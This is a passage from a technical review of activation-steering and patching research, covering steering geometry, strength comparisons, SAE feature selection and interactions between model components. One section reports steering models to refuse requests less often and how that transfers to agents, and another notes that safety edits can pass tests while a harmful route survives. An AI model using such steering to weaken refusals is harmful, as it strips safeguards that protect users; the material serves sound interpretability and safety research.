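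An untrained direction can also produce this excess. Summed over sites, patching along the difference of means gave 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the mean gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

To find out how much of the excess depended on attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention weights at their unpatched values. This removed 58% of DAS's summed excess, but only 10% of the whole-state patch's effect. For a film review run through a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, patching the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T, while patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09T.

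The threshold calculation has less support. It describes the first block after the patch, but in the film review no head in that block raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02. The large rise came in later blocks. Simpler measures also predicted where attention would matter at least as well as the calculation did. The experiments establish that learned patches often work through changes in attention that natural patches don't produce, but they don't establish that this formula determines when that happens.

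A whole-state patch is also an imperfect standard for what is natural, because it copies an activation from one prompt into a run on another, and the mixture can itself be unnatural. In Pythia-410M, patching two words at one layer changed the output by about 120% of T.

### One coefficient, two changes

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. For example, adding a steering vector of norm 50 at right angles to an activation of norm 100 turns the activation by 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. If the activation has norm 50 instead, adding the same vector at right angles turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer.

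Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested these changes separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They first trained probes to detect these concepts. Scaling every activation to norm 1 barely changed the probes' accuracy. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 92.5% with the original activations and 92.4% with the scaled ones. A probe that received only the norm reached 53.4%, close to chance.

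They then compared two ways to steer an activation until its cosine with the concept direction equals a target γ. One rotates it and keeps the norm fixed. The other adds the concept vector and lets the norm grow. If the activation starts at right angles to the concept, the norm grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − γ²)

This factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. Both methods produce exactly the same direction, and on average they had similar effects on the concept. But at high γ, fixed-norm rotation raised perplexity far more and did more damage to scores on MMLU, the knowledge test. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.)

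Aparin and Gaintseva also tested multiplying the norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2 while keeping the angle fixed. At γ = 0.7, increasing the multiplier from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while measures of the concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In these tests, the norm mainly affected fluency, while meaning depended mainly on the angle.

They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the steered concept. Another possible explanation involves normalisation. The next block receives the same normalised input at either norm, but the later blocks' contributions change the direction of a longer activation less. Making the activation 20% longer has the same effect on its direction as reducing every later contribution by a sixth. This might help by weakening the later blocks' reaction to an unnatural state, but the experiments don't test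 either explanation.

A larger norm didn't always help. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference. It is unclear why the norm mattered in one comparison but not the other.

### Steering the answer instead of the decision

Near the output, a direction that researchers associate with a concept may partly overlap with the direction that makes one answer more likely. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, checked for this when they steered three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. The models played one-round, two-player games with two options and answered with the letter J or P. The steering direction represented how strongly the payoffs favoured one action.

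Ferraz and colleagues removed the component that favoured one letter over the other and steered again. The effect almost disappeared at layer 79, close to the output, but mostly remained at layer 65. The intervention at layer 79 had mostly been changing the answer letter directly, so it provided little evidence about how the model used the payoffs.

They also counterbalanced the prompts, so each letter stood for each action equally often. This prevents a preference for one letter from looking like a preference for one action, but it can also hide a strong artefact. Suppose steering raises the probability of J from 50% to 80% whatever J stands for. The favoured action's probability then rises to 80% in half the prompts and falls to 20% in the other half, so the average stays at 50%. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude the intervention did nothing. Reporting the effect on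 the letters as well as on the actions would reveal the problem.

With the letter component removed, steering at layer 65 shifted both Qwen models' probabilities for the two letters towards the favoured action in all nine games where that action was better whatever the opponent did. When the models generated their choices again, the effect was not clearly larger than that of a random direction.

### Recovery from an irrelevant push

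Sometimes a model's output returns to the requested topic while steering is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

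McKenzie and colleagues tested five models on 38 prompts. They set each feature's strength so that another language model scored first attempts at about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B) restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Adding an instruction to notice and correct digressions raised the 70B model's restart rate to 31.7% and its improvement rate to 14.8%.

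Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and very strong steering made the text repetitive or incoherent. At intermediate strengths, a response may begin off topic and become relevant by the end, so the measured effect of steering can depend on how much of the response the researcher scores.

McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 SAE features whose activation differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features with similar activation frequency and size were ablated instead, the rate was 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. This suggests that some of the 26 features help cause recovery, though most recovery continued without them.

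McKenzie and colleagues interpret the behaviour as internal monitoring, but a simpler possibility is that the model responds to the irrelevant text it has already written. They found the 26 features by pairing prompts with mismatched, unsteered answers, so these features can respond to irrelevant text even without steering. The comparison between models is also uncertain. They steered the 70B model at layer 33 with features learned at layer 50, because this gave better results, and they tested too few models to attribute the difference to size.

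### What random directions can rule out

The usual control, a step of the same length in a random direction, can show that an effect doesn't come from the step's length alone. In the strategic games, random directions had almost no effect on the two Qwen models, but they did affect Llama, which makes Llama's response to the payoff direction harder to interpret.

This control is easy to pass because a random step barely moves the activation along any particular direction. With 8,192 dimensions, a random step of length 100 typically moves the activation only about one unit along an answer-letter direction, or along the direction that activates a hidden unit. A learned direction that works through either of these directions would easily outperform random ones. The control shows that the learned direction matters, but not why or whether the model normally uses it.

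Steps of equal length can also differ in how much they disrupt the model. Aparin and Gaintseva kept an activation's norm and its alignment with the concept fixed, and turned the rest of it towards other directions. Perplexity increased least with random directions and most with principal components, along which natural activations vary most. Uniformly random controls can therefore underestimate the damage that a step of the same length does along directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim likewise found that uniformly random directions are a weak baseline in GPT-2.

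Shuffling the labels gives a stronger control. Ferraz and colleagues reassigned the payoff values among the games and estimated the steering direction again, which preserves the estimation method and the natural variation of the activations. In both Qwen models, the true direction had more effect in the nine games than each of three shuffled directions. But with three shuffles, the smallest p-value a permutation test could give is 0.25. Even a convincing result would show only that the direction depends on the payoffs. Comparing the direction's effect with that of a whole-state patch, or checking which units and attention heads become active, provides more evidence about how steering changes the model's behavior.

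### Why strong interventions are still useful

Unnatural internal states may not matter to someone who steers a model to change its behaviour, as long as the result is reliable and the side effects are acceptable. Strong interventions show what a network can be made to do, which Ferraz and colleagues call susceptibility. They distinguish it from recruitment, the network's use of the same information during an ordinary choice. In the base Qwen model, the internal payoff signal didn't predict choices once they had accounted for the payoffs themselves, but steering along the signal still changed the model's preferences. An intervention confined to ordinary processing might not have revealed this effect.

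The distinction also matters for safety. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour may suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use, leaving the original route in place. The edit could pass its tests and still fail when another input activates the original route.

Some research questions require unnatural states. Ordinary inputs can't separate two variables that always change together, so a researcher has to change one without the other. Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows both the value and the danger of doing so. Suppose that a network's decision depends on the sign of

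y = a − b + ½(c + d)

and that a and b are always equal on natural inputs. Raising b from 1 to 3 in the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) changes y from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision. This correctly shows that the output depends on b when the other values stay fixed. It would be wrong to conclude that b determines the network's ordinary decisions, because on natural inputs a always cancels it.

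## Comparisons made at a single strength

Researchers often compare two directions, methods or models by steering at the same strength in each case and measuring which effect is larger. The result can reverse at another strength, because one effect may begin at a lower strength while the other eventually grows larger.

Pharmacologists have separate names for these two properties. A drug's potency depends on how much of it a patient needs, and its efficacy on how large its effect can become. The usual measure of potency is the EC50, the dose that produces half of the drug's largest effect, so a lower EC50 means a higher potency. The same terms work for steering, with strength in place of dose. Suppose that two directions raise the rate of some behaviour, in percentage points, by

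effect = cap · s² / (EC50² + s²)

where s is the steering strength. Direction A has a cap of 40 points and an EC50 of 2, and direction B has a cap of 90 points and an EC50 of 8.

| Strength | Effect of A | Effect of B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 18.0 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 39.4 | 72.0 | 1.83 |

The curves cross at a strength of about 6.6. A is more potent and B has the higher efficacy, but a single row of the table isn't enough to establish either. For instance, B gives 18 points at a strength of 4. That result would also fit a curve with A's cap and an EC50 of 4.4, or one with A's EC50 and a cap of 22.5 points. At a strength of 16, those two curves would give 37 and 22 points, while B gives 72.

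Curves of this shape that differ only in EC50 never cross, but the gap between them closes as both approach the cap. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that increasing the strength raised the tool-call rate from near zero to near one in five models. If these models were compared at a single strength, they would look alike at either end of that range, and in the middle the comparison would mostly measure how much strength each one needs.

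### The same steering in chat and in agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength on single-turn chat prompts, but someone may then use it in an agent, which works over several turns and calls tools. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether a given strength has the same effect in both settings. He derived steering directions from chat prompts and used them to make six models refuse requests more often or less often. The agent received the same requests, word for word, inside instructions for using dummy tools. Most tests used 200 requests in each setting, and each covered at least five strengths.

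In an earlier study, Pinto had summarised each model by a gain ratio:

gain ratio = effect of steering in the agent / effect of steering in chat

The agent setting amplified steering if the ratio was above 1 and weakened it if the ratio was below 1. That study measured each ratio at one strength. The new study computed it at many strengths and also fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting. The EC50 is the strength at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.

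| Model and aim | Midpoint, chat | Midpoint, agent | Agent ÷ chat | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.067 to 1.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 10.050 to 0.835 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 2.607 to 0.873 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 3.877 to 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 2.011 to 0.905 |
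| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | not scored |
| Starling-7B, less refusal | 7.3 | 6.9 | excluded | excluded |
| OLMo-2-7B, more refusal | 16.7 | 37.1 | excluded | excluded |

The gain ratio crossed 1 in all five combinations that Pinto scored, so each was an amplifier at one strength and an attenuator at another. In Llama, steering had 7% of its chat effect at one strength and 111% at the highest. Llama's classification also depends on how the results are summarized. It is an amplifier by the ratio at the highest strength, but an attenuator by the ratio of the areas under its two curves, which is 0.966.

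In OLMo, potency and efficacy changed in opposite directions. When steering was meant to reduce refusal, the agent needed about 31% less strength to reach the midpoint of the curve. Both fitted curves ended at the same floor, but steering could remove about 18 percentage points less refusal in the agent. Steering therefore looked stronger in the agent at low strength and weaker at high strength.

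Similar gain ratios can also accompany opposite shifts in the strength needed. Llama's ratio was 1.002 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratio for more refusal was 1.040 at a strength of 53, with overlapping 95% intervals. But Llama needed more strength in the agent than in chat, while Qwen needed less. Both strengths are well above the midpoints. If steering is close to its full effect in both settings at these strengths, a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of how much strength either setting needs.

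### An apparent shift caused by collapsed output

In the table, the fitted midpoint rose most for OLMo when the aim was more refusal, more than doubling in the agent. Pinto excluded this result because the curve extended past the point where the agent's output broke down. The analysis counted only coherent responses. At a strength of 30, just 23% of responses were coherent, and nearly all of those were refusals. At 43, two of 200 were coherent, and the measured effect was back near zero.

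Those two responses inverted the fitted curve and put its midpoint at 37.1, between the two strengths. The fitting code also gave the last point, which was the least reliable, the greatest weight, because it could not compute an uncertainty for that point and substituted the smallest value it allowed. Finding where the observed responses cross the halfway level, without fitting a curve, gives a shift of −3.6 instead of +20.4. Pinto accepts neither number. The exclusion also weakened his case that shifts occur in both directions, because it removed the largest positive shift.

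### Why only the sign of the shift is defensible

Using a midpoint avoids the need to choose one strength, but the midpoint still depends on the model's scale. Gemma's shift of −886 is about seventy times Qwen2.5-7B's shift of −12.4 for the same aim, but as ratios the two are almost identical (0.62 and 0.63). Dividing each chat midpoint by the model's activation norm reduced the spread across the six valid combinations from 479-fold to 22-fold. Without Gemma, the normalised spread was 2.7-fold. A share of the norm is therefore a better unit than a raw coefficient, but it does not make strengths interchangeable between models.

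The size of the shift also depends on the analysis. It varied by up to a factor of three when Pinto fitted five kinds of S-shaped curve, and the kind he had chosen in advance fitted best in only one of five cases. In three of the five cases, the shift at 25% of the full effect differed from the shift at 75%, so the agent's curve was not just the chat curve moved sideways. The sign was more stable. In every valid combination, at least 93% of the 56 ways of analysing the data gave the same sign, so he defends only the sign.

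Even the sign of the shift is less certain for Llama, the only valid case in which the agent clearly needed more strength. Excluding strengths above a validity limit raised its shift from +1.01 to +1.35, but the 95% interval then ran from −0.03 to +1.59, which includes zero. The evidence that agents can need less strength comes from three models, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo and Gemma. Qwen2.5-3B had no clear shift in either direction.

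Differences in activation norm don't explain the pattern. Norms were 9–14% smaller in the agent, so a given step was relatively larger there, and every model should have needed slightly less strength. But Llama needed more, and Qwen2.5-7B needed 37–64% less, a much larger reduction than the norms would predict.

Pinto also tried to forecast the shifts from measurements made before generating any text. The forecasting measure had ranked the earlier models perfectly. Before testing Gemma, he registered the prediction that its shift would be positive and, after normalisation, the largest of all, but the shift was negative. Another of his registered predictions also failed, but that result explained why the earlier study had found no gain ratio for three model families. With wider ranges of strengths, he could compute a ratio for every combination, so the missing ratios were due to the choice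 of strengths and not to the models.

The study covers only refusal, with dummy tools and models of at most 12 billion parameters. Besides the agent format, the two settings differed in that only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance, which could account for some of the shift. One person directed the work, and an autonomous AI system designed the tests, ran them and scored the results. Others can refit the midpoints from the released records, but they cannot recheck which responses were refusals because the records omit the generated text. The finding that a gain ratio changes with strength depends much less on these choices than the finding that shifts go both ways.

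### Giving each method its best strength

Methods can instead be compared at the strength that suits each one, but this can make the results too favourable. Pinto points to a study of directions transferred between models in which one method had a 71% win rate at the best strength for each pair of models, but an average effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength. Picking the best strength after seeing the results can explain part of such a gap. If steering did nothing, and noise independently made each of four strengths look helpful half the time, at least one would look helpful in 94% of cases. Choosing the strength on some prompts and scoring it on others removes this bias.

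Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *AxBench*, the benchmark that started a dispute about steering with SAE features. They used 500 concepts for each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. For every method and concept, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, picked the strength that did best on five of them, and scored it on the other five. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

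Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-of-means directions 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Each response's score is the harmonic mean of its ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one in six SAE-steered responses received no zero ratings.

Wu and colleagues report choosing a separate strength for every concept, although *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the benchmark as using one strength for all features. A shared strength therefore can't explain the low ranking. Poorly chosen strengths could still contribute, since coarse ratings on five instructions are a noisy basis for choosing among 14 strengths.

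Wu and colleagues also compared methods across a range of strengths, plotting how well each method included the concept against how well the model still followed instructions. Among the steering methods, their own supervised method, ReFT-r1, included the concept best at every level of instruction-following.

### A narrow range, and clamping versus adding

Other researchers later tried to reproduce a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower. Low strengths had no visible effect, and high ones produced repetitive nonsense. The best strength was about half the activation's norm, or twice the feature's largest recorded activation, and the useful range around it was narrow.

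That range also depended on the prompt. When they asked the model who it was, it described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced nonsense at 11. When they asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 led to a clear mention of the tower. Neither strength worked for both prompts. Braun (2025) similarly reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering which works on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. The midpoint of an average curve can therefore suit few individual prompts.

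The Eiffel Tower feature scored 0.44 on 400 prompts at its tuned strength, while telling the model to mention the tower scored 1.67. Prompting also scored higher in the benchmark, but the benchmark used a different model, judge and concept, so 0.44 should not be read as an improvement on its 0.165.

The two experiments gave different results on how to apply a feature. Adding takes the usual steering step, cv, where v is the feature's direction and c is the chosen strength. Clamping sets the feature's activation to c, so if the current activation is z, the step is (c − z)v. Adding and clamping are identical wherever the feature is inactive. Where it is already active, clamping takes a smaller step, or a step backwards if z is greater than c. Wu and colleagues found clamping worse, with an average of 0.088 against 0.165 for adding, though the gap was small at the later layer of the larger model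 (0.120 against 0.140). In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping increased mentions of the tower without harming fluency.

The benchmark searched for a good strength for each method. The Eiffel Tower experiment tested clamping only at the strength that had been best for adding. Clamping did better than adding at that strength, for one feature in one model, but it is not known whether the best clamped setting would beat the best added one.

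### Which features, and which labels

Later work suggests that the choice of features matters at least as much as the choice of strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) strongly amplify a feature on a neutral prompt and check whether the words associated with it become more likely. They discard features that score low on this test. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B beside the original results.

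| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| All SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Selected SAE features, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original scores. Much of the improvement came before they selected any features, since their rerun with all features scored 1.5 times the original at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31, perhaps because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that rerun, selecting features raised the scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also removed the concepts whose features failed the test, while the other methods' scores still include them.

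*From Input to Output* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by plotting the score against the share of concepts kept, using 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Its own filter, which also considers what activates a feature, gave 23.2% more area under the curve than using all features and 30.5% more than the filter of Arad and colleagues. By these figures, Arad and colleagues' filter did about 6% worse than no filter, so its benefit in the larger model may not carry over to this smaller one.

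Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. They clamped each feature and chose its strength from 20 values by cross-validation. On several sites' topics, the features scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. A random sample of 100 features with their original labels scored about as poorly as in the benchmark, which suggests that most of the gain came from better labels and matches, not from tuning the strength. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the new concepts may have been easier to include.

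## How directions interact when changed together

Steering with several vectors, or removing a whole circuit (a set of components that together perform a task), changes several things at once. The combined effect can differ greatly from the sum of the separate effects, so features and strengths that work well individually may not work as expected together.

### The interaction of two interventions

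Let y(a, b) be the output after a step of size a along one direction and a step of size b along another. The interaction effect is

I = y(a, b) − y(a, 0) − y(0, b) + y(0, 0)

Measuring it takes four runs of the model: one with both steps, one with each step alone and one with neither. The result is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. Take the invented output

y = b + a³ + ab

| a and b | Effect of a alone | Effect of b alone | Joint effect | Interaction | Share of joint effect |
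|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,110 | 100 | 9% |

Suppose that moving a distance a along one direction and b along another changes a model's output by a³ + b + ab. When both steps are 0.1, b alone has 100 times the effect of a alone, and the sum of their separate effects is 9% smaller than the joint effect. When both steps are 2, a has four times the effect of b, and the sum is 29% smaller. The interaction term, ab, keeps growing with larger steps, but its share of the joint effect eventually shrinks because a³ grows faster.

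For small steps, the interaction is approximately

I ≈ ab · ∂²y/∂a∂b

where the mixed second derivative describes how the slope along one direction changes with movement along the other. Here it is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is exactly ab. Like the curvature term in attribution patching, the interaction falls to a quarter when the steps are halved, so small interventions tend to look additive.

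For two vectors δ₁ and δ₂ added at the same site, the approximation becomes δ₁ᵀHδ₂, where H is the Hessian. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) prove that the approximation's error shrinks with the cube of the step size. Zhang and Wang leave out these interaction terms when they correct attribution patching one component at a time. Covering every pair of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would require estimating 523,776 such terms.

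At any step size, the interaction equals δ₁ᵀH̄δ₂, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the region between the four runs (neither change, each change alone, and both together). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a patched component and the parts of the network that bypass it. Two directions can therefore interact strongly even if their mixed derivative is zero at the natural state.

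### Where interactions come from

The table gives an invented output for each of five common sources, with the interaction at two step sizes.

| Source | Output | Interaction, both steps 1 | Interaction, both steps 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | min(a + b, 3) | 0 | −1 |
| Threshold | max(0, a + b − 3) | 0 | +1 |
| Normalisation | a / √(4 + a² + b²) | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Redundancy | max(a, b) | −1 | −2 |
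| Gating | ab | +1 | +4 |

With saturation, the output has a ceiling, so two steps that each raise it can't both count in full. With a threshold, neither step is enough alone, but the two together can cross it, which is also why mixtures of directions were informative about activation plateaus. With normalisation, one step lengthens the activation, and rescaling then shrinks the other's contribution. With redundancy, either step alone is enough to produce the effect. With gating, one step controls how much the other affects the output.

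The mixed derivative at zero is zero in the saturation, threshold and normalisation examples, so a calculation at the natural state would miss all three interactions. *H-Sets* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the Hessian to find features that interact but not to score their importance, because the Hessian can underestimate how strongly they interact.

Attention is a common gate, since a head multiplies the information from each earlier token by a weight. If one intervention raises the weight by δ₁ and another changes the information by δ₂, the change in their product includes an extra term, δ₁δ₂, beyond the interventions' separate effects. Predictions based on slopes omit this term.

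Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for interactions between single neurons in the attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B. They steered pairs of neurons in different layers while the model translated English words into French. The correct word's score peaked when the two neurons were steered at different strengths. They describe this as an interaction, but adding two separate response curves with different peaks would give the same result. Calculating I from the four runs would distinguish these explanations. Either way, one multiplier for all neurons would be a poor choice. Their method re-estimates the effects after each adjustment, which accounts for interactions without measuring every pair.

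Normalisation links an attention head to the feed-forward block that follows it, so removing the head's contribution changes the block's input and output, even if the block itself is unmodified. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the change in output exactly. To first order, it is the slope of the block's response multiplied by the removed contribution, and the remainder grows roughly with the square of that contribution. Removing only the feed-forward block doesn't change the head's output, because the head comes first.

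### Backup components

The best-studied case of redundancy is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name in sentences like Nanda's about John and Mary. Three "name mover" heads normally copy the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

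Gong and colleagues prove that while the main components work, a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This change includes all of a head's interactions with the removed heads, including those among three or more heads at once.

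This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Ablating other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. Holding normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983, which rules out normalisation as the source of this interaction.

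The same components can help or harm depending on what else is present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's 144 heads into the 26 in this circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the outside heads lowered the preference for the correct name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating every head therefore lowered the preference less (3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (4.75).

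They also found that the "backup" label covers different behaviours. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

A head can also look unimportant on its own because its effect depends on other heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from this circuit. Three heads had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs. A researcher who shortlists heads by their separate effects would discard these three before testing any pair.

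### Why patching and removal disagree

Redundant components can each look sufficient when patched and dispensable when removed. Khemais explains this with a model in which the contributions of several carriers add up to a score. The answer is A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

Suppose three carriers each contribute −0.5 on the tested input and everything else contributes a total of +0.5, so the score is −1. On the input that supplies the patches, each carrier contributes +1.

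| Intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch one carrier | +0.5 | A |
| Patch two carriers | +2 | A |
| Remove one carrier | −0.5 | B |
| Remove two carriers | 0 | tie |
| Remove all three | +0.5 | A |

Patching any single carrier changes the answer, but removing any one of them does not, because patching moves the score three times as far. Patching moves it by the difference between the carrier's contributions on the two inputs, which is 1.5 here. Removal moves it by the size of the carrier's contribution on the tested input, which is 0.5.

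The effect of patching a carrier doesn't limit the effect of removing it, or vice versa. A carrier that contributed +5 on both inputs would have no effect when patched between them but a large effect when removed. Finding no effect with one method is therefore weak evidence about what the other would find.

The carriers' effects in this example add in the score, so the carriers interact only in the answer, where taking the sign introduces a threshold. The backups in GPT-2, however, change their contributions when the name movers are missing. Reporting both the score and the answer helps distinguish these two kinds of redundancy.

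Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values in a list. In one network, patching a single feed-forward block changed the answer in 85% of cases, but removing the corresponding directions from its weights still left 57% of answers correct. The search had found only one site where a patch was enough to change the answer, so this result is better evidence for the distinction between differences and levels than for redundancy.

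In a larger test, Khemais compared the additive theory with 39 ablations in five networks. The theory predicted the answers less well when the measured interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed when Khemais applied it to all 39. A large interaction is a useful warning that the theory may predict poorly, but these experiments don't establish a reliable cutoff.

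In a real language model, patching the same attention head can have different effects depending on which run is patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the activation of one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads between a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Inserting the clean activation into the corrupted run raised the model's preference for the correct name by 2.575, while inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The activation moved the same distance each time, so the gap of 2.281 comes from the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

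### How far SAE features add up

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the separate effects of SAE features predict their joint effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. Each feature adds its direction, multiplied by its activation, to the model's activation vector. They removed random subsets of these contributions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then recorded an output, such as the difference between two words' scores.

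Each of the 16 features had a 50% chance of being kept, so a typical run removed about eight. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues ran 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a model of the output and 128 to test it. An additive model has a constant and one effect for each feature, and a pairwise model adds an effect for each of the 120 pairs.

Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the output's variance that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. SAR₁ is the residual of the additive model, and SAR₂ is that of the pairwise model. If each feature stays independently with probability p, they prove that

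SAR_r = (1/V) · Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (average interaction of B)²

where V is the variance of the output and the sum runs over every set B of more than r features. The average is over all ways of keeping or removing the other features. For a pair, the interaction is the four-run formula above, and at p = ½ its square has a weight of 1/16. (Sobol indices, from global sensitivity analysis, divide variance in the same way.)

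The residual can be small even when the interaction is large. In the example y = b + a³ + ab, switching steps of size 2 in a and b on and off at random gives outputs of 0, 8, 2 and 14, with a variance of 30. The interaction is 4, which is 29% of the joint effect, but SAR₁ is only (4²/16)/30, or 3.3%. SAR₁ is much smaller partly because variance squares the effects, and partly because the best additive model accounts for some of the interaction by using the average effect of a, which is 10, instead of its effect alone, which is 8.

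Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, for a total of 18 settings. The behaviours included copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. The median SAR₁ ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so an additive model explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt in every setting.

The features were less additive in earlier layers. For factual recall in Llama, the median residual was 28% at layer 8 and 9% at layer 27. The residual fell between the earliest and latest layers in eight of nine comparisons. The residual fell equally often for arbitrary directions, so part of the decline is probably because fewer layers remain to be computed.

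Ma and colleagues tested whether the choice of features mattered by replacing the 16 contributions with random rotations of them, which span the same space and add up to the same total. SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the gap was wide for verb agreement (2.2% versus 12.0%) but negligible for number comparison (6.5% versus 6.6%).

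Part of this advantage may come from the sizes of the contributions rather than their meaning. Suppose the output is x² and one large contribution moves x from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 4, and there is no second contribution for the first to interact with. If a rotation splits the contribution into two steps of 1, each step alone raises the output by 1, but both together raise it by 4, so the interaction is 2. Rotation can thus turn the curvature along one dominant feature into an interaction between several smaller pieces, whether or not the feature means anything.

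Modelling pairs still improved the predictions. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets not used to fit the model. It rose in all 18 settings, from an average of 0.9782 to 0.9959. The subset with the highest predicted output fell short of the best available subset by 2.7% of the output's range with the additive model and 0.5% with the pairwise model. Replacing the pairs with an equal number of random three-feature terms gave worse results in every setting, so the improvement didn't come just from having more coefficients.

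### Interaction and intervention size

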